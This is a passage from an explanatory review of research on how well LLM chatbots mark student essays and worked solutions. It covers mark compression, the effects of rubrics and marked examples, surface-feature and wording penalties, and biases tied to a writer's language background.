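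Marks for single criteria varied more, with typical standard deviations of up to about 5 points. GPT-5.1's marks for one criterion, credibility, had an intraclass correlation of only 0.50. Combining seven marks reduces this variation. The psychology student asked for a single overall mark with no rubric, so a second try might well differ from the first by more than you would expect from these figures.

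### Do AI graders mark too high or too low?

The three models in the study by Corsi and colleagues marked lower than the lecturers, by between 1.5 and 3.6 points on average. In the same year, Times Higher Education covered the paper by Kay and colleagues under the headline *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026), but the two studies agree much better than that headline suggests.

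Kay and colleagues chose 50 essays of about 1,500 words from a set of 450 to cover a wide range of marks. One lecturer had marked each essay, and the average mark was 66.1. Both versions of ChatGPT marked all 50 under four conditions. In the first, the chatbot got the rubric and the essay. In the second, it got the rubric and marked the essays one after another in the same chat. In the other two, it also got some human marks for comparison, either alone or with the marker's comments.

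With just the rubric and one essay, GPT-5.1 marked 3.6 points lower than the lecturers on average, much like the models that Corsi and colleagues tested. GPT-4o marked 1.2 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. When the essays went into one long chat, both versions marked about 7 points higher than the lecturers, with averages just over 73. When the chatbot also had human marks to go on, its marks were still 2 to 5 points too high.

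Kay and colleagues don't know why a long chat raised the marks. They speculate that the model's standard drifts as it works through the essays, but they did not check whether later essays got higher marks than earlier ones. Students should know about this result because many of them revise in one conversation. If the psychology student pastes in a second draft below the first and the mark goes from 66 to 70, the second draft may be better, or the long chat may have pushed the mark up.

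Both studies showed the same compression, and it was, if anything, worse in the bioscience essays. Kay and colleagues fitted a model of how ChatGPT's marks changed with the lecturers' marks. It predicts that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay the lecturer gave 50, and about 67 to one the lecturer gave 80. On those figures, ChatGPT could hardly tell a bare 2:2 from an outstanding First. The average mark was reasonable only because the errors at the two ends largely cancelled.

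Whether AI marks higher than humans depends on the AI's average mark, which varies with the model, the prompt and even the length of the conversation. A 66 was above average for GPT-5.1 in a fresh chat, where its marks averaged about 62 or 63, but well below its average at the end of a long one. A student who sees only the mark can't tell whether it is above or below the AI's average. In every study, though, students near the top of the class usually get too low a mark and students near the bottom too high a one.

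Times Higher Education reported a 40-mark gap between an AI grade and a human one, but that was for one criterion, organisation, on one essay. ChatGPT's overall marks were closer but still ranged from 24 points below the lecturer's to 21 above.

ChatGPT's marks for single criteria were generally less reliable, even when its overall average was close to the lecturers'. In the long-chat condition, GPT-4o marked "content" 16 points higher than the lecturers on average. With one essay at a time, it marked "presentation" 8 points lower. The overall mark hid these errors because some were too high and others too low. A breakdown by criterion is therefore the least dependable part of the reply, though a student may ask for one to see which part of the essay is lowering the mark.

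The chatbot agreed with the lecturers better on the reflective parts of the assignment, for which students had kept a log of how they researched and wrote the essay, than on the parts that look most mechanical, such as content, structure and citations. Kay and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they could not find a feature of the criteria that explained the result.

### The wider record, and where AI graders do best

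Many studies have found much higher agreement than this. Li and colleagues collected studies published between January 2022 and August 2025 and found QWK values from −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.97. Excluding the extremes, most QWK values and correlations were between 0.30 and 0.80. They did not calculate an average because the studies used different measures, and some reported only their best result while others gave a range. This selective reporting probably makes the published figures higher than the agreement an ordinary user would get.

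Of the 65 studies, 55 tested essays from language learning, where the marker mainly wants to know how well the student writes, usually in English as a second language. Only seven tested essays for courses in which the student has to know the subject. Those seven are the relevant ones for a psychology essay, but they are too few to conclude much from. The studies also used old models, with GPT-4 appearing in 32 and GPT-3.5 in 22.

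Better models tended to agree more closely with human markers, and GPT-4 usually beat GPT-3.5. Agreement also tended to be higher on well-known public collections, such as ASAP, a set of scored school essays, and TOEFL11, a set of essays written for an English test, than on the smaller sets of work that researchers gathered from real classrooms. Human markers also agree more closely on standardised tests, and a model may have come across some of the public essays and their scores in its training data. Even on the public collections, a simple prompt does not always work well. Corsi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mizumoto and Eguchi in which a GPT model without marked examples got a QWK of only 0.39 on TOEFL11, and 0.62 once the researchers added measurements of the language in each essay.

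The third condition was detailed guidance, including essays that a human had already marked. In a study by Masikisiki and colleagues, ChatGPT's agreement with human markers rose from 0.14 to 0.53 when the prompt included example essays ranging from weak to strong, and that of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, rose from −0.10 to 0.32. Yancey and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on short essays by English learners almost as closely as the raters agreed with each other, but only when it was given marked examples. It still did worse than an older kind of scoring program trained for the task.

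With long university essays, marked examples seem to help less. In two conditions, Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT human marks to teach it the department's standard. Agreement improved for a few criteria, but the gains were small and inconsistent, and ChatGPT's marks were still compressed. Corsi and colleagues deliberately left out marked examples to find out what the model could do by itself. They argue that a model given a department's marked work is really a scoring system built on that work, so its success shows how useful the examples were. That choice suits their purposes, but their results can't show how well an AI grader would do with a large, carefully chosen set of marked essays from the same module, which few students have.

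Some studies of content courses have found high agreement. In one that Li and colleagues include, GPT-4's marks on secondary students' physics essays had a correlation of up to 0.91 with those of trainee physics teachers. That was the highest correlation among several groups, and it used marks averaged over repeated runs and detailed rubrics for a specific piece of physics. Markers have less to disagree about in physics essays with a known right answer than in an essay on eyewitnesses. By contrast, Corsi and colleagues cite Gaggioli and colleagues (2025), who tested AI graders on 67 Italian university essays and found agreement with the instructors so low that it could have been chance.

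Better models might close the gap, and agreement did improve from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But in the bioscience study, GPT-5.1 was less consistent from one chat to the next than GPT-4o, and it compressed its marks about as much. ChatGPT had already reached version 5.5 by the time Kay and colleagues submitted their paper.

Every figure in this section comes from a model that many students no longer use. Corsi and colleagues recommend that universities test an AI grader on their own marked work and test it again whenever the model changes. Companies can update a chatbot's model without announcing it, so a student who found last term that its marks were close to the department's can't be sure that they still are.

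## What standard does the AI apply when the student states none?

The chatbot's 66 implies some standard, but the student never supplied one. "What grade would this get?" doesn't specify the level of study, and an essay that would impress an A-level examiner might earn a 2:2 in the second year of a degree. It doesn't specify the task either, so the chatbot can't tell whether a good account of eyewitness research is a good answer to the question the lecturer set. A law lecturer and a psychology lecturer would want different things from the same 1,500 words. The chatbot also had to choose a scale, and it picked UK degree classes, presumably because the spelling or the references looked British. It had no information about the module, so if the lecturer had spent three weeks on police line-ups, the chatbot couldn't tell that an essay that skipped them was missing something the lecturer would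 expect.

The text that an LLM learns from must include plenty of essays, marking guides and tutors' comments. When a student states no standard, the model most likely gives the mark and criticisms that usually accompany similar writing. This is an inference. Corsi and colleagues describe the models' marks as shrinking towards a "learned prior", a default acquired in training, but they measured only the marks and did not trace them back to any training text.

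What researchers have shown is how the marks move when somebody fills one of the gaps. Kim, in *The Art of Crafting Prompts for Essay Grading with ChatGPT*, had an older ChatGPT model mark 2,687 essays about iPads in school, written by pupils in grades 4 to 8 (roughly ages 9 to 14). Human markers had given them 4.03 out of 7 on average. When the prompt cast ChatGPT as a grader for elementary school students, its average mark was 3.23. For college students it was 2.41, and for graduate students 2.34. When the prompt named no level at all, the average was 2.02, harsher even than the graduate standard, although the writers were obviously children. (The comparison isn't quite clean, because only the prompts that named a level also called ChatGPT "an essay grader".)

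The level affected how high ChatGPT's marks were much more than how it ranked the essays. In all four cases, its marks accounted for 36% to 42% of the variation in the human marks.

Naming criteria changed the marks less. Kim tried three lists, built around structure, content and argument; grammar, coherence and relevance; and ideas, organisation and language. The average marks were 1.90, 2.03 and 1.99 respectively. Kim suggests that ChatGPT applies its own criteria whichever ones the prompt names. But the lists overlap, and pupils who organise an essay well tend to do the other things well too, so a teacher using each list might also have given similar marks. Still, if today's chatbots behave like Kim's, adding "I'm a second-year undergraduate" to the request would change the psychology student's mark more than adding "consider critical evaluation".

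### Why a full rubric still leaves part of the standard unstated

A student can paste in the department's rubric, but the education researcher Royce Sadler argued that a rubric can't fully determine how good an essay is. His paper *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) deals with open tasks, which have no single correct answer and where two very different pieces of work can be equally good.

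Some rubric cells say how much of a quality the work has, from hardly any to a very high level, while others describe features typical of work at that level. The short version of Cambridge's criteria that Corsi and colleagues used in some of their prompts does both. A First shows "excellent range and command of material", while an upper second shows "good knowledge" and is "organised, clearly argued". Someone who has marked a few hundred Cambridge essays knows roughly where good becomes excellent, but anyone else can tell from these words only that excellent is better than good.

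Sadler thinks the missing part can't be written down in more detail, because judging complex work takes skill, and a non-expert could not reach the right verdict by following a set procedure. Sadler also argues that even markers who made no mistakes would grade many essays differently if they judged them criterion by criterion instead of as a whole, because a fixed list leaves out special qualities that a reader of the whole would notice. For example, a rubric may have no row for redefining the question in a way that makes everybody else's answer look naive.

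Still, departments adopted rubrics so that students could see the grounds for a grade and markers would be less arbitrary, and a lecturer's unexplained overall judgment gives a student very little to work with. Sadler's argument also assumes that each essay has a "true" level of quality for the two methods to measure, which Sadler admits begs a question. Even without that assumption, words like "good" mean something definite only to a reader who already knows the standard.

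Marked examples can supply some of what a rubric's wording leaves out. Three of last year's essays, marked 58, 65 and 72, would show how much criticism of the evidence the department counts as good. A model given those essays in the prompt would not have to guess the standard from an adjective. On this argument, rubrics should help an AI grader a little and marked examples should help it more.

### Twenty-seven ways to ask for a mark

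Before their main comparison, Corsi and colleagues tested the part of that prediction about rubrics with 27 prompts, which combined three versions of each of three parts.

| Part of the prompt | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No rubric | One line on each degree class, plus the names of the university's criteria | The university's full rubric |
| Calibration | None | Share of students who get each degree class | The same shares, plus a warning that AI markers bunch marks in the middle |
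| Scoring strategy | Give a mark directly | Judge each criterion, then combine | Choose the degree class, then a mark within it |

Even the least detailed prompt specified the level, discipline and scale, which the psychology student had left open. But none of the 27 prompts had a place for the question the student was answering or for anything about the module, so the models had that information only if the submission contained it.

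The full rubric helped none of the three models. Compared with using no rubric, it changed the average gap between the model's marks and the lecturers' by at most 0.06 marks for Claude and GPT-5.4, and widened it by 1.26 marks for Gemini. The table below gives the typical error (root mean squared error, in marks) for four of the prompts on the practice assignments.

| Prompt | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
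|---|---|---|---|
| Barest prompt | 11.68 | 9.84 | 9.34 |
| Barest prompt plus full rubric | 10.93 | 11.86 | 9.20 |
| Barest prompt plus share of students in each class | 10.55 | 8.72 | 9.35 |
| Best of the 27 | 10.45 | 8.58 | 8.76 |

When a rubric was pasted into an otherwise bare request, as a student would do, Claude's error fell by three quarters of a mark. It fell slightly more when Claude was told how many students get each class, and adding the rubric to that information brought no further improvement. Claude may have learned little from the rubric beyond a better idea of where marks usually lie. These results come from single pairs of prompts out of many, so they could also be due to chance.

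The shares were the most useful addition overall. Across all the prompts, they brought Claude's and Gemini's marks about half a mark closer to the lecturers'. They did not make GPT-5.4 more accurate, and they lowered its marks, which were already too low, by 0.9. The warning about bunching improved no model and made Claude slightly worse. It also lowered Claude's and GPT-5.4's marks slightly further, so asking a model to use the whole scale did not help it recognise a First.

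Scoring strategy had a clear effect only on Claude, which performed best when it chose the degree class before the mark. Gemini performed better with the full rubric when the prompt also told it to judge one criterion at a time.

The best prompt therefore differed by model. Claude did best with the shares and the choice of class first, without a rubric. Gemini did best with the shares and marking by criterion, also without a rubric, though its prompt did name the university's criteria because an instruction to judge them one at a time has to list them. GPT-5.4 did best with the one-line descriptions, the shares with the warning, and marking by criterion. So each model did best with short criteria or none, rather than the full text.

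The best prompt also differed between universities. Gemini did best without a rubric overall, but at Cambridge its best prompt included the full rubric. A prompt's rank among the 27 at one university barely predicted its rank at another, with rank correlations between −0.61 and 0.53 and a median near zero. I would not conclude that each university needs its own prompt, because Cambridge had only 27 practice essays and Nottingham 32, and Corsi and colleagues think the best prompt at each university may have come out ahead by chance. The choice of prompt changed GPT-5.4's typical error by 0.7 marks, Claude's by 1.2 and Gemini's by 3.3. Errors of about nine marks remained with every prompt.

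### Rubrics, marked examples and the studies that disagree

Li and colleagues linked detailed guidance to better agreement, which sounds like the opposite result, but their finding concerns rubrics and examples together. *Investigating the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Reflective Assessment Methods* (Masikisiki, Marivate and Hlophe, 2023), one of the two studies they cite for this link, used two prompts that both described the rubric, and only the second added marked essays. The rise in agreement with the second prompt is therefore evidence for examples, not rubrics.

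This evidence is also weak. Masikisiki and colleagues used 17 reflections by third-year medical students, four of which an educator had altered to represent different scores. If those four were also the examples in the prompt, the prompt already contained the marks for nearly a quarter of the test. The results also include a correlation of 1.59, which is impossible.

Xiong and colleagues ran a much better test. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, mark 500 pupils' stories from each of Grades 6, 7 and 8. Every prompt included the rubric and the writing task. Without examples, QWK was about 0.63. Adding marked examples raised it to about 0.70. They then redesigned the prompt to include one example for each score from 0 to 4, each followed by an explanation of what in the story had earned that score. With this prompt, QWK reached 0.81, 0.85 and 0.89 for the three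 grades.

The redesign also changed other parts of the prompt, including the descriptions of the task and the skill being tested, but without examples the redesigned prompt reached only 0.68 to 0.73. Examples therefore added 0.06 or 0.07 to the ordinary prompt and 0.12 to 0.18 to the redesigned one. The explanations probably account for part of that difference, and better-chosen examples might too. The explained examples also spread the marks out, which Corsi and colleagues' warning had failed to do. Under the ordinary prompts, the model gave more of the strong stories a 2 than a correct 3 or 4.

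Examples don't always work. In *Adoption of Large Language Model for Improving Grading Timing* (Gray and Fragoso-Diaz, 2026), ChatGPT 5.2 marked 69 papers on engineering ethics using a rubric and a set of sample papers. Its marks matched the instructors' agreed marks on 42% of the papers. Kappa was 0.17, and a weighted kappa that gives credit for near misses was only 0.25. The instructors gave 30 papers the top mark, while ChatGPT gave it to seven. Nearly all the instructors' marks were in the top two levels, which lowers any kappa. The samples may also have lowered agreement. The instructors had produced them with ChatGPT's help instead of using past students' work, so they may have reflected ChatGPT's idea of an excellent paper more than the instructors' own. In the bioscience study by Kay and colleagues, real human marks brought only small and inconsistent gains on 1,500-word essays.

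A model's age doesn't explain whether a rubric helps. Corsi and colleagues saw no benefit, but GPT-OSS-120B, a newer model, gained a lot from a rubric in another study, so newer models haven't necessarily absorbed so many rubrics that another adds nothing. That study, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), compared full rubrics with very short prompts in five open-weight models. On nearly 25,000 American school essays with a single overall score, the full rubric raised QWK for all five, from 0.12 to 0.30 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.53 to 0.60 for the best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On essays by English learners, scored separately on three criteria, it lowered QWK for all five. On another collection with six criteria, the results were mixed, and the best model fell from 0.32 to 0.24.

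The same GPT-OSS-120B, given a full rubric and no examples, reached 0.63 on the stories and 0.30 on the school essays. The quality of the marks therefore depends on more than the model and whether it has a rubric.

Kucia and colleagues' results suggest that long descriptions help when the model gives one overall mark and hinder it when it gives several. But the collections also differ in who wrote the essays, so the type of marking may not be the cause. Corsi and colleagues also wanted a single overall mark, but found no benefit from the full rubric.

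The kind of assignment seems to be the better explanation. In a standardised test, the rubric describes one kind of task and the human raters are trained to apply it as written, so a model that follows it closely will move towards their marks. A university's criteria have to cover every essay in the department, and Bloxham and colleagues found that experienced lecturers don't all apply the same ones. A model could follow such a rubric and get no closer to the lecturer's mark, because the lecturer was not quite following it. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, which would require marking the same essays with both a general rubric and a task-specific one.

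### Does each criterion have its own effect on the score?

A chatbot that has the rubric can still form one general impression and use it to score every criterion. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look inside the model. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) did this in *Inside the Scorer* with 25 open-weight models and 75 answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan. Human raters judge the answers on criteria such as grammar, vocabulary, cohesion and relevance to the task.

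An LLM turns a text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, until it produces the next word. Huang and colleagues read these lists at the point where the model would write its score. For the longer answers, a simple formula could predict the human raters' score from these numbers fairly well, so the models did hold information about quality.

They then took 26 strong answers and had another LLM write versions that were worse on just one criterion. For grammar, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give". Two trained raters checked that they could tell which criterion had been made worse. Subtracting the worsened versions' numbers from the originals' gave a direction for each criterion, which is a pattern of numbers that represents, for example, "better grammar". For the longer answers, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct.

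The last step was to add a direction to the model's internal numbers while it scored a damaged answer. If the model judged grammar separately, adding the direction for better grammar should raise the score of an answer with bad grammar more than adding the one for better vocabulary. Five of the six directions raised the score, but the matching direction raised it by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one on scales that went up to 5 or 6, a difference of less than 2% of the effect. Spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect on scores of any kind.

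Human raters may do something similar. A good overall impression tends to raise all of a rater's separate marks, which researchers call a halo effect. A model trained on human writing might reproduce it. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether this was the cause, because they had only overall human scores.

These were also base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and the largest was far smaller than the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Their scores matched the human ones only modestly, with a typical correlation of 0.41. Since every model saw the same prompt, the experiment can't show whether pasting in a rubric changes a chatbot's mark. It does give another reason to distrust a breakdown by criterion, because if chatbots work in the same way, a 68 for structure and a 62 for critical evaluation may be one judgement with some variation added.

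### Worked solutions need an answer and a scheme for partial credit

For a statistics exercise, the missing standard is more definite, since it consists of the right answer and a scheme for part marks. A chatbot given neither must solve the problem before it can mark the solution, and if it solves the problem wrongly, it may mark a correct solution down.

Solving the problem is not enough, as an exam question from the University of Notre Dame shows. Someone throws a stone from the top of a 40-metre library at 20 metres per second, 30 degrees above the horizontal. The question asks when the stone lands, how fast and at what angle, and whether it reaches a pool that starts 50 metres away. It lands in the pool after about 4.1 seconds, 70 metres out. Suppose a student gets one sign wrong and treats the stone as thrown downwards. The student gets 2.0 seconds and 35 metres, and concludes that the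 stone falls short. The landing speed and angle are still right, because the sign cancels when the vertical speed is squared.

A marker who looks only at final answers would pass one part out of three, while one who rewards method and penalises a slip only once would take off a mark or two. The student could get anything from a third of the marks to nearly all of them, even though both markers know the correct answer.

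Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, had four instructors and GPT-4o mark 20 handwritten answers to a physics question. For the first ten, they used a rubric with six broad skills, each worth up to three points. The instructors' marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.88, and adding GPT-4o as a fifth marker made it 0.89. The second figure is weak evidence that GPT-4o agreed with the instructors, because four people who agree with each other will keep it high even when the fifth marker strays. On the three middling solutions, the instructors hardly agreed with each other (0.28).

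For the other ten solutions, they used a checklist that gave points for particular steps and results in each part of the question. The instructors now agreed closely even on middling work, at 0.89. With GPT-4o included, agreement was between 0.77 and 0.90, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. Because these were different solutions, the checklist may not fully explain the closer agreement.

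Tang and colleagues then added one marked example to the prompt, a solution that had earned full credit. Agreement on the middling solutions fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. The instructors had given one of these solutions 14.5 out of 20 on average. GPT-4o gave it between 9 and 13 without the example and between 3 and 6 with it. Another solution, which the instructors had scored under 7, got between 6.5 and 10 without the example and between 12.5 and 16 with it.

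The result comes from ten solutions and one ageing model, so it can't establish a rule. But it makes sense alongside the result from Xiong and colleagues, whose prompts included an example for every score. A perfect solution shows what earns full marks, but not how many marks to take off for a wrong sign. This matters to students because the marked example they are most likely to have is the model answer at the back of the textbook.

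Research on worked solutions also suggests that explicit marking schemes matter. Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Morris and colleagues, in which an LLM-based scorer agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other on nine of ten maths questions from a US national test. They also cite a 2025 study by Mok and colleagues as evidence that models without a marking scheme can be inconsistent or too generous, which is a risk for a student who uploads a solution without one.

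### Why state the criteria anyway

Pasting in the department's rubric gives the student something to check the chatbot's verdict against, though it may not bring the chatbot's 66 any closer to the lecturer's mark. If the chatbot comments "evaluate the studies more critically", the student can look up what the department expects of a 2:1 and reread the essay with that in mind, rather than having only the choice to accept or ignore the comment.

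A student can check a mark against the criteria only if the reply refers to them. Corsi and colleagues told the models to leave any reasoning out of their replies, which suited an experiment about marks. Xiong and colleagues' redesigned prompt instead required the model to pick out evidence in the pupil's story, connect it to a description in the rubric and, if the story was close to a boundary, explain why the neighbouring score fitted less well. A student can ask a chatbot for the same things, then check whether the evidence is in the essay and fits the description.

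This can't show that the 66 is right, because a model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at the mark. But the student can check the explanation against the essay and the rubric without knowing how the model produced it. For example, the chatbot originally told the student to cite more recent research. If the department's rubric asks only for relevant evidence, the student can keep the older papers and spend the evening on critical evaluation.

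## What changes the mark besides the quality of the work?

An AI grader can give different marks to two essays that make the same argument from the same studies. One essay may have longer sentences or more spelling mistakes, read as if its writer learned English as a second language, or come with the message "I worked really hard on this". A fair marker would ignore the message. But most departments include clear writing in their criteria, so a lower mark for clumsy sentences or poor spelling is a mistake only if the department would have taken off less.

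### The surface of the text

Corsi and colleagues measured how closely marks followed features that software can count without understanding the argument. For each of their 608 test assignments, they calculated the word count and 32 measures of vocabulary, readability, sentence structure, cohesion and error. Lecturers' marks correlated reliably with five of these 33 features: how uncommon the vocabulary was, two readability formulas, and the numbers of grammar and spelling errors. The three models' combined mark correlated reliably with 20.

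Many of the 33 features measure nearly the same thing, so the researchers grouped features that rise and fall together into six broader components. These components and the student's university together explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks, between 32% and 37% in each individual model's marks, and 11.1% in the lecturers' marks.

Some of that gap has nothing to do with prose. The prompts included the share of students at each university who get a First, and a rough calculation from the average marks suggests that university alone explains about 12% of the variation in the AI marks and 4% in the lecturers' marks. Lecturers' marks also contain more random error, which no feature of the text can explain. If lecturers' marks are as reliable as in Laming's better year, the components and university would explain 15% to 24% of the variation in true scores. The gap remains after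 both adjustments, but it is smaller than in the headline figures.

The percentages also don't show how much the mark changes. The table below converts the regression results into marks, comparing an average assignment with one that is higher on a given component than about five in six others.

| Component | Effect on lecturers' mark | Effect on combined AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Length and density of information | +2.3 | +1.9 |
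| Richness of vocabulary | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Sentence complexity | 0.0 | +0.9 |

Length and vocabulary affect lecturers' marks about as much as the AI's. They explain more of the variation in the AI's marks mainly because those marks are closer together, so a two-mark effect makes up a larger share of the variation. Sentence complexity was the only component that raised the AI's marks but had no detectable effect on lecturers' marks, and it raised them by less than one mark. A student could not expect to raise the eyewitness essay from 66 to a First by rewriting it in longer sentences.

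These are also correlations, so the models may have given credit for something else that tends to come with complicated sentences. The pattern varied by university. At Manchester Met and Cambridge, the AI marks correlated more strongly with most of the 33 features than the lecturers' marks did, but at Nottingham this was true of only 14.

Critics complained that the essay-scoring programs that came before LLMs rewarded length (Perelman 2014, cited in Corsi and colleagues). LLMs seem to have less of this fault than one might expect. On nearly 25,000 American school essays, Kucia and colleagues found that human scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of words, while scores from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.47. On two collections of essays by English learners, the model's scores correlated with length about as strongly as the human scores in one (0.39 against 0.37) and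 more strongly in the other (0.33 against 0.18).

Kucia and colleagues take the result on the school essays to mean that the model kept to the rubric while the humans confused length with quality. But longer essays often develop their arguments further, and a good marker should notice that. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, lean towards this second explanation. They had six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4, score more than 5,000 essays by school pupils and by undergraduates learning English. They then read the essays on which the models and the human raters disagreed most. The models had often been too generous to short essays that addressed the question but barely argued for an answer. They had been too harsh on long, well-developed essays with small mistakes, and the models' comments pointed to those mistakes.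 Every essay that got the top human score contained at least one error that a grammar checker could detect, so the human raters had let some errors pass.

Scale compression complicates this finding. Humans mostly give short essays low scores, so a grader that pulls every score towards the middle will be generous to them even if it ignores their length. Such a grader will also be harsh on the best essays. Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that they had no dataset that could test whether human raters are more tolerant of errors.

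The evidence on grammar is firmer because each criterion was scored separately. When Kucia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B score essays by English learners on a scale of 1 to 5, its scores for grammar and for conventions such as punctuation were about a point below the human raters'. Its scores for cohesion, or how well the parts of the text connect, were only 0.12 below. Grammar and conventions scores were still about a point lower when the prompt included the full rubric. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the human raters were lenient as long as the message was clear. The prompts also never mentioned that the writers were learners, so the model may have graded them by native-speaker standards.

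Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI grade your essays?*, found much the same in another language. They had 37 teachers rate stories by 20 German pupils in Years 7 and 8 on ten criteria, using a six-point scale. Each story was rated by three to seven teachers, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Five LLMs each rated the same stories ten times. GPT-4o's ratings for spelling and punctuation had a correlation of 0.85 with the teachers', but for the main part of the story, where the suspense has to build, the correlation was only 0.39, which could be due to chance. OpenAI's o1-preview rated content higher than the teachers did and spelling lower. It gave plot logic an average of 5.2, compared with the teachers' 3.9, and spelling 2.9, compared with their 3.4, though the difference in spelling could be due to chance.

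The teachers' overall verdict correlated much more strongly with plot logic (0.90) and the main part (0.88) than with spelling (0.61). For both GPT-4o and o1-preview, the correlation between spelling and the overall verdict was 0.89. Seßler and colleagues warn that the models may give surface features too much weight. That is a reasonable reading, but GPT-4o's ratings for nearly all the criteria rose and fell together, so its spelling rating may partly reflect a general impression of the story. The sample of twenty stories is also very small.

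### The same answer in different words

Unlike these correlations, an experiment can isolate the effect of wording by changing it and keeping an answer's content the same. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 20 maths questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They then made three more versions of each answer: one with grammar and spelling errors, one in casual language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides"), and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B scored every version from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

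| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The losses were close to zero for maths and programming, so a student who uploads a worked solution in scrappy English has much less to worry about than one who uploads an essay.

Jadhav and colleagues suspect that the cause is LLMs' training text, where casual writing appears mostly in social media posts and forum threads, and formal writing in books and papers. A model could then learn to associate formality with quality, and an instruction in the prompt would not remove that association. They did not test this, but it fits the Taiwanese experiment on the internal workings of LLMs, where spelling and punctuation affected scores most.

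The size of the penalty should be treated with some caution. The researchers wrote all the essays themselves, and no human marked the rewritten versions, so nobody knows how many marks a lecturer told to ignore style would have taken off. Rewriting an argument in slang also tends to blur it. But blurring can't easily explain why non-native phrasing, which changes articles and prepositions more than ideas, lowered Llama's marks by more than a point.

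### Who the writer seems to be

If an AI grader takes marks off for non-native phrasing, it will treat groups of students differently even if it isn't told who they are. Researchers have asked whether LLMs detect a writer's background from the prose, and whether this changes the marks they give.

Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained an older language model, XLNet, only to score essays, and found differences between demographic groups in its internal numbers. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on about 5,600 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native speaker of English, and scored the essay from 1 to 6.

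GPT-4o declined to guess gender for about 92% of the essays, and gender made little difference to its scoring errors. It guessed the first language of nearly everyone and was right about 82% of the time, but about 90% of the writers were native speakers, so answering "native" every time would have been more accurate.

GPT-4o's average error was about 0.2 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones among the writers whose background it guessed correctly. Among those whose background it guessed wrongly, the difference was close to zero and slightly in the non-native writers' favour. Yang and colleagues conclude that bias is stronger when the model recognises the background. But the guess and the score came from separate sessions, so the guess can't have caused the error. The essays with the most visible traces of another language were probably both the easiest to identify and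 the hardest to score as a human would. A larger error also doesn't always mean a lower mark. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study of GPT-4 by Yancey and colleagues that found no significant difference by gender or first language.

The largest recent test of whether a writer's first language affects the mark is *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026). It covers 12,100 essays from an English test by speakers of 11 languages. Trained raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. The grader was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which Gayed had trained further on 480 marked essays, so it was not the kind of chatbot a student would use. Within the same band, it gave higher scores to writers from European-language backgrounds than to writers from East Asian ones. On a scale that runs to 5, the gap was 0.33 points for medium-band essays, 0.30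 for high-band essays and 0.21 for low-band ones. The model also placed in the high band 86% of the German speakers' essays that raters had put there, but only 52% of the Japanese speakers'.

Gayed gives two possible explanations but can't tell which is right. The model may be biased, reacting to habits of phrasing and organisation that the rubric doesn't mention. Or the bands may be too coarse, and the model may have detected a real difference because European writers' essays were nearer the top of each band.

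Gayed's figures somewhat support the second explanation. Ranking the languages by how many of their speakers' essays reached the high band gives almost the same order as ranking them by how much the model favoured them. German and Hindi speakers had the most high-band essays and were among the three groups the model favoured most. Japanese, Arabic and Korean speakers had the fewest and fared worst. This is the pattern to expect if groups that write better English overall also write better essays within each band. The contrast between Europe and East Asia also looks less important, since Hindi speakers did better than Spanish and Italian speakers. Bias could still account for part of the gap, and only finer human scores for the same essays would show how much.

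Students sometimes also tell a chatbot who they are. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) studied how such information affects comments, rather than marks. They gave 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama models. For each essay they varied only one sentence of the prompt, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or a note that the student had a learning disability, and compared the words in the comments. When the prompt mentioned a student's race, language or disability, the models often gave more praise and less substantive criticism on the same essays. Earlier research they cite found that teachers do something similar, in some cases for fear of seeming racist.

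When the researchers gave the models only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent, so the risk is greatest for a student who volunteers the information. Someone who types "I'm dyslexic, so please bear with me" above the eyewitness essay may get a kinder reply that leaves out the criticism they need. Tan and colleagues counted distinctive words and interpreted them by hand, so their study doesn't show how much this would hurt a student's next draft.

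### How the student asks

Almost all the evidence on AI marks comes from prompts that ask the model to mark somebody else's work. Corsi and colleagues, for example, prompted it to act as an experienced examiner. The psychology student, by contrast, asked in a chat window about an essay that the chatbot would naturally assume was the student's own, and the verdict went to the student.

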